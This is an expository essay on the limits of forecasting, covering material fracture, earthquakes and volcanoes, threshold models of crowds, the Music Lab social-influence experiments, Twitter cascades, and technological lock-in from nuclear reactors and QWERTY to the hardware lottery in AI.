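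When the limit was low, the first break made the whole bundle collapse, as in Pradhan and Hansen's model. With a higher limit, fibers broke in bursts that stayed about the same size for a long time and then grew rapidly before the collapse. With no limit, the average burst never grew, because some fibers were always strong enough to stop a burst from spreading.

Kádár and colleagues looked for a warning in record bursts, those larger than any before them. In a steady random series, records become rarer because each new one has to exceed more earlier values. If records start to come faster, the process is accelerating. In two simulations with 100,000 fibers each, the bundle with a finite limit produced 22 records, which came in quick succession near the end, while the bundle with no limit produced 4. Kádár and colleagues conclude that failure can be forecast only between a lower and an upper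 bound on disorder.

The upper bound on strength is less worrying than the lower one, because a bundle without an upper bound has no final catastrophic burst to warn about. No real material contains infinitely strong parts, but Kádár and Kun (2019) found in *System size dependent avalanche statistics in the limit of high disorder* that a small bundle with a high but finite bound behaves as if it had none. The acceleration appears only in bundles above a certain size, so a small test piece might give no warning even if a large structure made of the same material would.

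Mogi's earlier experiments had similar results. *Fracture of a Semi-infinite Body Caused by an Inner Stress Origin* describes three patterns of shocks that depend strongly on the material's structure. Uniform materials tend to have a main shock with no foreshocks. Moderately uneven ones have foreshocks and then a main shock, and very uneven ones have a swarm of shocks with no main one.

Heterogeneity can therefore make failure either harder or easier to predict. When the worst flaw differs greatly from piece to piece in a batch, it is harder to say before testing how much load a particular piece will bear. Once that piece is under load, a moderate range of weak spots inside it makes its failure easier to see coming, but a very wide range may hide it again.

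### Volcanoes and faults

These results are harder to apply to a volcano or a geological fault, because nobody can choose its flaws or control its load. Vasseur and colleagues think tiny pores are unlikely to control failure on that scale. Larger flaws probably do, but someone would have to identify them and measure the distances between them before using the correction.

Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, are forecasting the next eruption of an underwater volcano about 500 kilometers off Oregon. An earlier method, based on how the seafloor swells between eruptions, gave a correct one-year window for the 2015 eruption about seven months before it happened, but then became unreliable because the rate of swelling kept changing. Lei and colleagues instead fit a version of the oscillating curve from the rocket tanks to both the swelling and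 small earthquakes. The curve has seven adjustable quantities, and researchers had previously applied it to volcanoes only in hindsight.

The team keeps each forecast secret but publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, which would expose any later change. It issued the first in November 2025, and the twelfth uses data up to October 28, 2026. After the next eruption, the team will publish all the forecasts, including any failures. It plans to define a successful forecast only after opening the files, but a success would be more convincing if the definition were fixed in advance.

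Earthquakes have been even harder to predict. Some seismologists argue that a large earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop, so its beginning would look like that of thousands of others. Sornette accepted that there were no useful predictions yet but thought it presumptuous to call prediction impossible.

The best-known test took place at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted another around 1988, with a 95 percent chance that it would come before 1993. Scientists installed many instruments there to detect any precursors.

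The earthquake came on September 28, 2004, more than a decade late. Its location and its magnitude of 6.0 were about as predicted. In 1934 and 1966, a foreshock of about magnitude 5 had come 17 minutes before the main shock, but 2004 had no such foreshock, and the instruments recorded no clear warning in the preceding days. The forecasters had also been overconfident. The five earlier intervals ranged from 12 to 32 years, with a standard deviation of 7 years, and they got a narrow prediction window only by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception that had come ten years early.

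As of 2025, seismologists could estimate the probability of a large earthquake over a given period, but could not predict its date. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated a 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Seismologists can forecast the number of aftershocks fairly well, because their rate usually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. The failure forecast method assumes roughly the reverse, that the rate of warning signs rises in inverse proportion to the time left before failure, but the activity before large earthquakes doesn't reliably follow this pattern.

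Even a strong foreshock is hard to recognize in time. On July 20, 2025, an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and nine days later one of magnitude 8.8 struck nearby. Only the second earthquake showed that the first had been a foreshock. Roughly one earthquake in twenty is followed within days by a larger one nearby. That chance is far above the everyday risk and justifies extra caution, but a forecaster who predicted a larger earthquake after each one would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

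## Hit songs and crowds: how small differences between people change collective outcomes

A riot can spread through a crowd much as breaks spread through a bundle of fibers, because each person who joins makes joining safer for everyone else. But changing one person in the crowd can result in a hundred rioters instead of one, whereas changing one fiber in a thousand usually has little effect on the load at which a bundle collapses.

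### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number or share of others who must join in before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 will wait until 80 others are rioting, perhaps because the risk of arrest is too high in a smaller group.

If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them will riot. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, two are enough for the next person, and so on. But if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window and nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters.

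The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so a survey of averages would not reveal the difference between them. Inferring a crowd's makeup from the outcome is just as hard. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds. If F(*x*) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share rioting at step *t*, then

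*r*(*t* + 1) = F(*r*(*t*))

The riot stops growing when it reaches a share *r* for which F(*r*) = *r*.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone riots if it is just above. A pollster who estimated the standard deviation from a random sample of 100 people would typically be off by about 0.9, which could easily put the forecast on the wrong side of the jump.

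### What a complete list of thresholds would achieve

If the model were exactly right, a forecaster who knew everyone's threshold could predict the outcome with certainty. The riot stops growing at the smallest number *L* for which no more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The forecaster could also tell how fragile the prediction was. For example, a crowd with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49 would still riot in full if one person's threshold changed from 1 to 2, because the other people with low thresholds would keep the riot going.

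In the evenly spaced crowd, however, recording one person's threshold as 1 instead of 2 could turn a correct forecast of one rioter into a wrong forecast of 100. Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance. Granovetter expects them to differ between situations, and they can change during a riot, for example when a large police force arrives.

The forecaster also has to know who will turn up. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of the crowds will have nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 percent will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent to join them. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same city. The outcome also depends on friendships. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated the evenly spaced crowd with friends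 counting for more than strangers, the most common result was usually one rioter instead of 100.

An early test suggests that partial knowledge of thresholds can be worse than none. In a 1977 dissertation that Granovetter describes, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages had adopted family planning. He inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her. He then related the thresholds to the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than those of a standard method that ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, the predictions became much better, and many were almost perfect. Granovetter warns that this wasn't a true forecast, because some of the characteristics could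 only have been measured after the women had made their decisions.

The model also assumes that people act exactly on their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability of rioting,

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold and *L* is the percentage of the crowd already rioting. With *m* set to 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level still has a 12 percent chance of rioting at each step. People could also stop rioting.

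This randomness made some crowds more predictable and others less so. At Granovetter's critical point, when everyone followed the rule exactly, nearly all members rioted in about a quarter of the simulated crowds of 100, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. With randomness, all of these crowds reached full participation within about 25 steps, because people who joined by chance filled gaps in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the riot from spreading. Crowds of 1,000 reached full participation within 10 steps, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. Randomness made the outcome less predictable in crowds with so few potential instigators that they would otherwise have reliably stayed calm, because a few chance joiners could sometimes set off a riot.

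One person's threshold therefore matters most in a small crowd whose members behave consistently. The threshold model doesn't show how often real groups are close to such a tipping point. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same group make the same decision many times.

### One music market, run eight times

A real hit song has only one history, so nobody can check whether it would succeed if that history were rerun. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment, called Music Lab, that created several histories for the same songs at once. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, but had to rate each one they listened to, and could then download it for free.

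The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight also saw how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads, so these eight groups started out the same and differed only in who joined them and in what order.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between all pairs of groups. If a song got 2 percent of the downloads in one group, 3 percent in another and 7 percent in a third, the differences would be 1, 5 and 4 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be 3.3 points. The researchers then averaged this figure over the 48 songs.

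Some difference between groups would arise by luck alone, since a typical song got only about 17 downloads per group in the first of two experiments. To estimate how much, the researchers repeatedly split the group that couldn't see download counts into random halves, each about as large as one of the other groups, and compared the halves. The groups that could see the counts differed from one another significantly more than these halves did. Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in all eight of those groups than in the group that couldn't see the counts.

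In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs were in a single column, and the groups with download counts saw the most downloaded songs at the top. Unpredictability rose further. Making popularity more prominent probably caused much of this rise, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the counts themselves, because songs at the top of a list may get more attention even from people who ignore the counts. The share of participants who were female also rose, from 36 percent to 74 percent, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect.

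Better songs still did better on average. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without download counts, so "quality" here means how well the song appealed to these listeners when they chose for themselves. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while the middling songs varied most in rank.

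Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to pick hits because popularity depends partly on people copying one another, and that no amount of skill or information would remove this limit. This is true of information about the songs and listeners' general tastes, but someone who knew exactly who would arrive, in what order, and how each person would respond to the download counts could in principle do better. No record company has that information, so the conclusion holds in practice.

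### A count that changes what it measures

The Music Lab researchers changed the popularity they were measuring by showing download counts to every group except the ninth. A company that tests songs on listeners who can't see each other's choices, as in the ninth group, can learn which songs people like, but not which song will benefit from an early lead.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested how far the counts could mislead people. They inverted the songs' popularity, so that some of the 12,207 participants saw the least popular songs presented as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Like a self-affecting forecast, a false count can make itself more accurate. But the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

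Music Lab was a small, artificial market, so its results may not carry over to real ones. The songs were free, and the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, so a bad choice had little consequence. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, found similar results among 2,930 mostly older participants, so the result didn't depend on using teenagers. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and friends' opinions reinforce it. But real markets also last longer, which may give good songs time to recover from a poor start.

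The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt makes this second argument in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019). His reanalysis of the Music Lab data indicated that the results in the groups that saw download counts were gradually moving toward those in the group that did not. He also ran a new experiment long enough for popularity to settle, and the better option won in every trial. He attributes this to people who choose what they think is best. Many others follow the crowd, but there are enough of these independent choosers that a worse option gradually loses its lead.

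A simplified market with two songs shows how slowly an early lead gained by luck can fade. Suppose 60 percent of listeners ignore merit and choose each song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. The other 40 percent choose on merit, and 40 percent of them prefer the worse song. By luck, the worse song has 80 of the first 100 downloads. The next listener chooses it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. That is below its 80 percent share, so its share tends to fall. The share will eventually approach 40 percent, but each new download changes it less as the total grows, so it falls to 50 percent only after the two songs have about 3,200 downloads in total.

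Each Music Lab group made only about 800 to 1,000 downloads, spread over 48 songs. Salganik and colleagues saw that unpredictability changed little toward the end, and took this as a sign that more participants would not have altered the results much. But a very slow correction would look much the same, so van de Rijt's objection is serious. It limits how long we should expect a lucky hit to last, though it doesn't make next month's hit easier to predict.

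The correction can also fail completely. Suppose the 60 percent who copy always choose whichever song is ahead, however small its lead. Once the worse song leads, it gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76 percent of new downloads, so it stays ahead permanently, which is called *lock-in*. In this example, lock-in happens whenever more than one listener in six copies the leader.

*The marginal majority effect* (2024) finds the same condition in data on choices between two items, in matters of both fact and taste. An early lead can lock in if the pull of a slight majority is stronger than the effect of the difference in quality, but the group corrects itself if that pull is weaker. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, also argue from an experiment that social influence need not make a market unpredictable. Whether early luck lasts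 therefore depends partly on how a website displays popularity, which its designers can change. Early adopters may similarly influence which of two competing technologies wins, though switching technologies is often harder than playing another song.

### Political parties that swap sides

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the Music Lab method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked 2,271 US Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. They randomly divided the participants among ten groups. In eight groups, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that group had so far been more likely than Republicans to agree with it, and in red if Republicans had been more likely to agree. The other two groups did not see this information.

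Seeing the parties' positions made Democrats and Republicans disagree more. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement rose from about 10 percentage points to 29. Among other participants, it rose from 8 to 21.

It also became harder to predict which party would support a given position. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one group was less likely to agree in another. Small gaps can change direction by chance, but some of these reversals were substantial. In one group, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other groups the reverse was true. When Macy and colleagues compared the eight groups in pairs, majorities of both parties had swapped sides in about 20 percent of cases.

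The first few answers had a lasting effect. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond to a statement had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who responded later. The gap in the groups without party information was less strongly correlated with the other groups' results, though the paper reports that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

Unlike the Music Lab groups, these showed no sign of converging as more people took part. Macy and colleagues had designed the display to prevent convergence by showing participants only which party was more in favor, not by how much. One dissenting answer therefore didn't weaken the signal unless it changed the color. This resembles the two-song market in which copiers always choose the leading song. They defend the design as realistic because people usually know which party backs an idea but not the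 exact percentages. They also accept that the groups might have converged if the experiment had gone on indefinitely.

Another concern is that people clicking through a survey have little reason to think hard. In a second version with 2,310 participants, Macy and colleagues offered a chance to win $100 for correctly predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Social influence was weaker but still produced unpredictable divisions. The gap between the parties in the groups without party information now predicted the outcome better than the first ten answers did, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. The prize may not have caused this, because participants also had to choose an explanation for each party's view before giving their own, which probably drew their attention to the issue itself.

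Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and asked participants to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican." The results therefore show that early luck can decide which party adopts a new issue. The researchers don't claim that the parties could as easily have swapped sides on abortion, and the results don't show this.

### How far a post will spread

Experiments can show that luck matters, but forecasters also need to know how much of a real outcome can be predicted. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict the size of Twitter *cascades*, the chains of reposts that follow an original post. They had far more data than is available for most social systems, covering 852 million posts from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular websites. They trained their models on the first three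 weeks and tested them on the last week.

The best model had an *R*² of 0.42 on all the posts, and 0.48 on those for which every kind of information was available. This is much better than the Fragile Families Challenge, but it leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Almost all of the model's predictive power came from one variable, the average number of reposts the same user had received in the past. Information about the content alone, including how often people had shared the same link before, gave an *R*² below 0.05.

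Adding more information improved the predictions only slightly, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that much of the remaining error is due to chance. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because their models used the website, subject category and general topic of each link but had no measure of how funny or shocking an article was. A model with such a measure might predict better.

To estimate a limit directly, the researchers simulated billions of cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They described each post's appeal by *R*₀, the average number of new reposts each share causes. They could start the same post from the same user 1,000 times and see how much its reach varied by chance. The table gives the highest *R*² a forecaster could achieve.

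| Appeal of the posts (*R*₀) | Forecaster's knowledge of appeal | Highest *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, between 0.2 and 0.3 | Perfect | 0.93 |
| Average of 0.2, varying by 15% | Perfect | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | Typically wrong by 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | Typically wrong by 30% | Below 0.6 |

When all posts are equally appealing, a forecaster needs to know only who posted first, because a user with a million followers reliably reaches more people than one with a hundred. Variation in appeal lowers the limit on accuracy, even when the forecaster knows each post's appeal exactly. Martin and colleagues suggest that this is because more appealing posts have larger and much more variable cascades. In the simplest mathematical model of spreading, where *R*₀ is the average number of people to whom each person passes a post, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *R*₀) people and the variance is *R*₀/(1 − *R*₀)³.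 Raising *R*₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the average from 1.25 people to 5, but it increases the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 10.

High predictability in these simulations therefore requires both similar posts and nearly perfect knowledge of them. The exact limit is much less certain, because it falls from 0.93 to 0.60 with a modest change in how much the posts' appeal varies, and nobody can observe that variation directly on the real Twitter. The simulations also leave out features of real networks, such as tight clusters of friends and limited attention. The simulations make a limit near the observed 0.48 plausible but don't establish it.

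The apparent limit also depends on how success is measured. *R*² is based on squared errors, so a few enormous cascades can dominate it. Fewer than 3 percent of the cascades reached ten or more reposts, so someone who always predicted fewer than ten would be right over 97 percent of the time without any skill. Martin and colleagues also cite an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variance in individual cascades, but its predictions matched the average size of cascades very closely.

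Forecasts also improve if the forecaster can wait for early results. Martin and colleagues considered only predictions made before a post appeared, and they note that methods that use data on the first reposts generally do much better. Early success helps to cause later success, so it is a precursor, like the first cracking sounds in a loaded material. A film studio can use opening-weekend ticket sales to forecast the total and adjust its advertising, but by then it is too late to make a different film.

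## Competing technologies: how early events can decide which design wins

People who buy a new type of machine often make it more useful to later buyers, because more users bring more spare parts, trained operators and money for development. Economists call this *increasing returns* to adoption. It can make a small early lead permanent, even if every buyer chooses sensibly and nobody buys a design just because it is popular.

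### Two kinds of buyer in a random order

In Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the buyers, called R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S-types, prefer B. Each buys once, when the old machine wears out, and chooses whichever technology is worth more at that moment. If *n*_A and *n*_B people have already chosen A and B, the values are:

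| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | *a*_R + *r* *n*_A | *b*_R + *r* *n*_B |
| S-type | *a*_S + *s* *n*_A | *b*_S + *s* *n*_B |

Here *r* and *s* are the value each earlier adopter adds for R-types and S-types, respectively. An S-type switches to A once A's lead exceeds (*b*_S − *a*_S)/*s*, and an R-type switches to B once B's lead exceeds (*a*_R − *b*_R)/*r*.

Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds $1,000 to its value, and each type of adopter values its preferred technology $9,500 more than the other. When A leads by 9 adopters, an S-type is $500 better off with B, but when A leads by 10, the S-type is $500 better off with A. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

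Until that happens, the lead moves up and down at random. The forecaster in the model knows the buyers' tastes and the technologies fully, but not the order in which the old machines will wear out, so as far as the forecaster can tell, the next buyer is equally likely to be either type. If the first ten arrive in the order R, R, S, R, S, S, S, R, R, R, A's lead goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2. By the standard theory of random walks, one technology reaches a lead of 10 after 100 buyers on average, with a standard deviation of about 80.

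At the start, each technology has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A leads by *d*, its chance is (10 + *d*)/20, which is 55 percent for a lead of 1, 70 percent for a lead of 4 and 95 percent for a lead of 9. Replacing one early R-type with an S-type lowers A's lead by 2 and its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The difference in the lead stays at 2 until the market tips, rather than multiplying with each new buyer as an error does at each bounce in pinball. A forecaster who waits and counts sales can make steadily better predictions.

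The technology with the more stubborn supporters is more likely to win. If R-types switch to B only when it leads by 20, while S-types switch to A when it leads by 10, A's chance of winning is 20/(20 + 10), or two thirds. A forecaster can calculate these odds in advance but can't predict which technology will win.

### When market shares are predictable

If earlier adoptions don't make a technology more valuable to later adopters, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead still fluctuates, but it becomes smaller relative to the market as the market grows, and A's share settles near 50 percent, like the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses.

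Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If each earlier adopter of a technology lowers its value to the next buyer by $1,000, R-types, who initially prefer A, switch to B once A leads by 10 adopters, which reduces the lead. After 1,000 buyers, A's share must be within half a percentage point of 50 percent, whatever order the buyers came in.

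A Pólya urn is a mathematical model whose behavior falls between a predictable split and a monopoly. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to introduce lock-in. The urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. One color takes over completely only if having more balls raises its chance of being drawn more strongly than it does here.

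Lock-in therefore requires the gains from adoption to outweigh the differences in taste. If a technology in the example with the $9,500 preferences stops improving after its fifth adopter, it can gain at most $5,000, so nobody switches and the two technologies share the market. But lock-in can become more likely when buyers take into account what later buyers will choose, as Arthur (1989) finds in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the published version of the model.

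An inferior technology can win even when the outcome is predictable. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes and choose between technologies A and B. A starts out worth $10,000 and gains $1,000 with each adopter, while B starts at $8,000 and would gain $3,000. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more, and each adoption widens its lead, so every later buyer predictably chooses A too. After ten adopters, A is worth $20,000, but B would have been worth $38,000 with the same number, so almost everyone is worse off than if all buyers had adopted B.

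A lock-in also gets harder to reverse with time. In the two-type example, when A's lead reaches 10, a subsidy of just over $500 would persuade the next S-type buyer to choose B. After another 100 sales of A, it would take more than $100,000.

### A submarine engine in the power station

Most nuclear reactors need a material to slow down neutrons and a fluid to carry away heat. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Their early rivals included reactors that used graphite and a gas coolant, and reactors that used heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Pressurized-water reactors, a type of light-water reactor, now dominate both the world's operating plants and those under construction.

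In the 1990 study *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, the economist Robin Cowan traced this reversal to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and light water suited that purpose. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, was ready in 1954. When the US government wanted a civilian plant quickly, it turned to the same naval team, which adapted a design for an aircraft carrier. The plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse lost money selling light-water plants at fixed prices, but the sales gave builders and operators more experience with light water than with any other design. France dropped its own gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

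The Navy's choice can be called a historical accident even though the Navy had good reasons for it. David (1999) explains in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that a historical accident needn't be irrational or even unpredictable. Its cause only has to be unrelated to what was economically at stake later. Small size mattered in a submarine but much less in a power station, which has plenty of room. A forecaster in 1956 who compared the designs as power stations would have had little reason to favor light water, but one who followed the Navy's spending would have had a useful clue.

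*Path dependence* means that the final outcome depends on the order of early events. It also requires that another design could have won, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Canada built its nuclear industry on heavy-water reactors, which can run on natural uranium and refuel without shutting down, and exported them to several countries. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors turn about 41 percent of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third for light-water reactors.

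It is much harder to show that the world missed out on a better reactor. Cowan treats light water as the inferior technology, but Britain ordered its first large advanced gas-cooled plant, Dungeness B, in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. Comparing today's reactors isn't a fair test either, because light water has had far more development than its rivals.

### The keyboard dispute

David's own example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1870s, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival makers soon found ways to do without typebars. Some offered a keyboard whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 percent of English words.

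Touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, used the QWERTY layout from the start. Typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices used, and offices had a reason to buy machines with the layout that most typists knew. Manufacturers could cheaply change their keys to suit typists, who couldn't easily change their habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

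David calls QWERTY "the wrong system" and cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s. These reportedly showed that retraining typists on the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later summary, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), criticizes a Navy study in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while 18 who had extra practice on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. The study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. One expert reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent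 on the keyboard, had run the experiment.

A more careful test in the 1950s, for the US government's General Services Administration, favored QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten similarly skilled typists who practiced on QWERTY. Early rivals to QWERTY also had a fair chance to compete. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a machine with a different layout. Frank McGurrin, whose victory in an 1888 contest had supposedly established QWERTY, won another contest in 1889 with 95.8 words a minute.

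Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, replies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite three studies in which Dvorak was faster, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Even a small advantage should help a product win in an ordinary market, but it may not make up for the time spent retraining. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes someone 5 percent faster, they have to type for about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to recover that time. A beginner would benefit immediately, but only in an office with Dvorak machines. The fact that hardly anyone switches is therefore weak evidence that the keyboards are equally good.

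The newest research weakens the idea that the QWERTY layout was a historical accident. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) searched a book by Mark Twain, about 145,000 words long, for words that would bring neighboring typebars together. They found 146 cases with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was thus an excellent solution to the problem of typebars jamming, though this doesn't explain why it outlasted typebars by so long.

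QWERTY is good evidence that a standard can remain in use after the reason for it is gone, but it only weakly supports the claim that markets settle on much worse designs. The quality of the winning design matters less to a forecaster than to a government deciding whether to intervene. If two designs are almost equally good, comparing their merits is even less useful for predicting which will win.

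### Many inventors, one invention

The record of invention suggests that some aspects of technology depend much less on accident. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on February 14, 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray. (Roughly) Daily (2025), which reprints an essay by Brian Potter, also notes that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. *Edison's Electric Light*, a history cited in *Progression of the Inevitable*, lists 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison.

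In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 cases in which more than one person independently made the same invention or discovery. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who invents it. Kelly (2010) reports that they found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railroad.

An invention can be more predictable than its inventor. Suppose five equally good teams are working on a problem, and each has a 70 percent chance of solving it within ten years. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent. But nobody can say which team will be first, and each may have a different design. The teams may also all fail together if they need the same missing component, as a good light bulb needed a good vacuum pump. Near-simultaneous inventions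 show that losing one inventor would often have made little difference, but they don't show that this is also true of losing a component every inventor needed.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that the lists show only that simultaneous discovery is possible, since nobody compiled them from a complete survey of ideas. They may also miss many cases. INSEAD Knowledge describes a way to find simultaneous discoveries in science from articles that share the credit, but notes that credit isn't shared this way in technology. An inventor who hears that someone else has the patent may abandon the work and leave no trace. And a list of inventions can't include a machine that was never built because everyone had committed to a design that couldn't lead to it.

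### What would separate the two views

Arthur's model is about which design wins, while Ogburn and Thomas asked whether anyone would invent a device at all. These views conflict only if the choice of design affects when a function becomes available or how well technology eventually performs it. A direct test would have to run history several times, as Music Lab did with songs. The nearest substitute is to compare countries that worked separately on the same problem.

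Nuclear power is a rough example of this. The Soviet Union first supplied electricity from a reactor to its grid in 1954, Britain in 1956, the United States in 1957 and Canada in 1962, each using a different design. All four countries had nuclear electricity within eight years of each other, so the timing depended little on the choice of reactor. But the four cases weren't fully independent, because all of the countries drew on the same physics and on knowledge from the wartime bomb projects.

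The later history of such countries could show whether the choice of design matters in the long run. If a country's costs stayed high for decades because it had picked the wrong design, and switching brought them down, chance early events would limit how well anyone could forecast performance as well as which design would win. If costs followed much the same course under different designs, a forecaster could predict them without knowing the winner. Steady cost trends across successive designs would support this second possibility.

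Steam cars show how hard it is to judge from one country's history whether early events decided which design won. Arthur traces gasoline's decisive lead in North America to one or two models that were temporarily better than steam cars between 1896 and 1898. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a modern steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. That suggests cars would have arrived even if steam had won, but the study was an engineering estimate, and steam never had the decades of mass production that would have tested it.

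### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea in AI research can likewise win because it suits the available computers and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers already had the main method for training deep neural networks in the 1980s, but the computers of the time were poorly suited to it. Progress sped up when researchers began using graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did similar work with a few GPUs.

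The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, suits GPUs because it can process all the words of a training text at once. But it compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Gu and Dao designed it to run fast on GPUs, which an unfamiliar design must do to be tested fairly.

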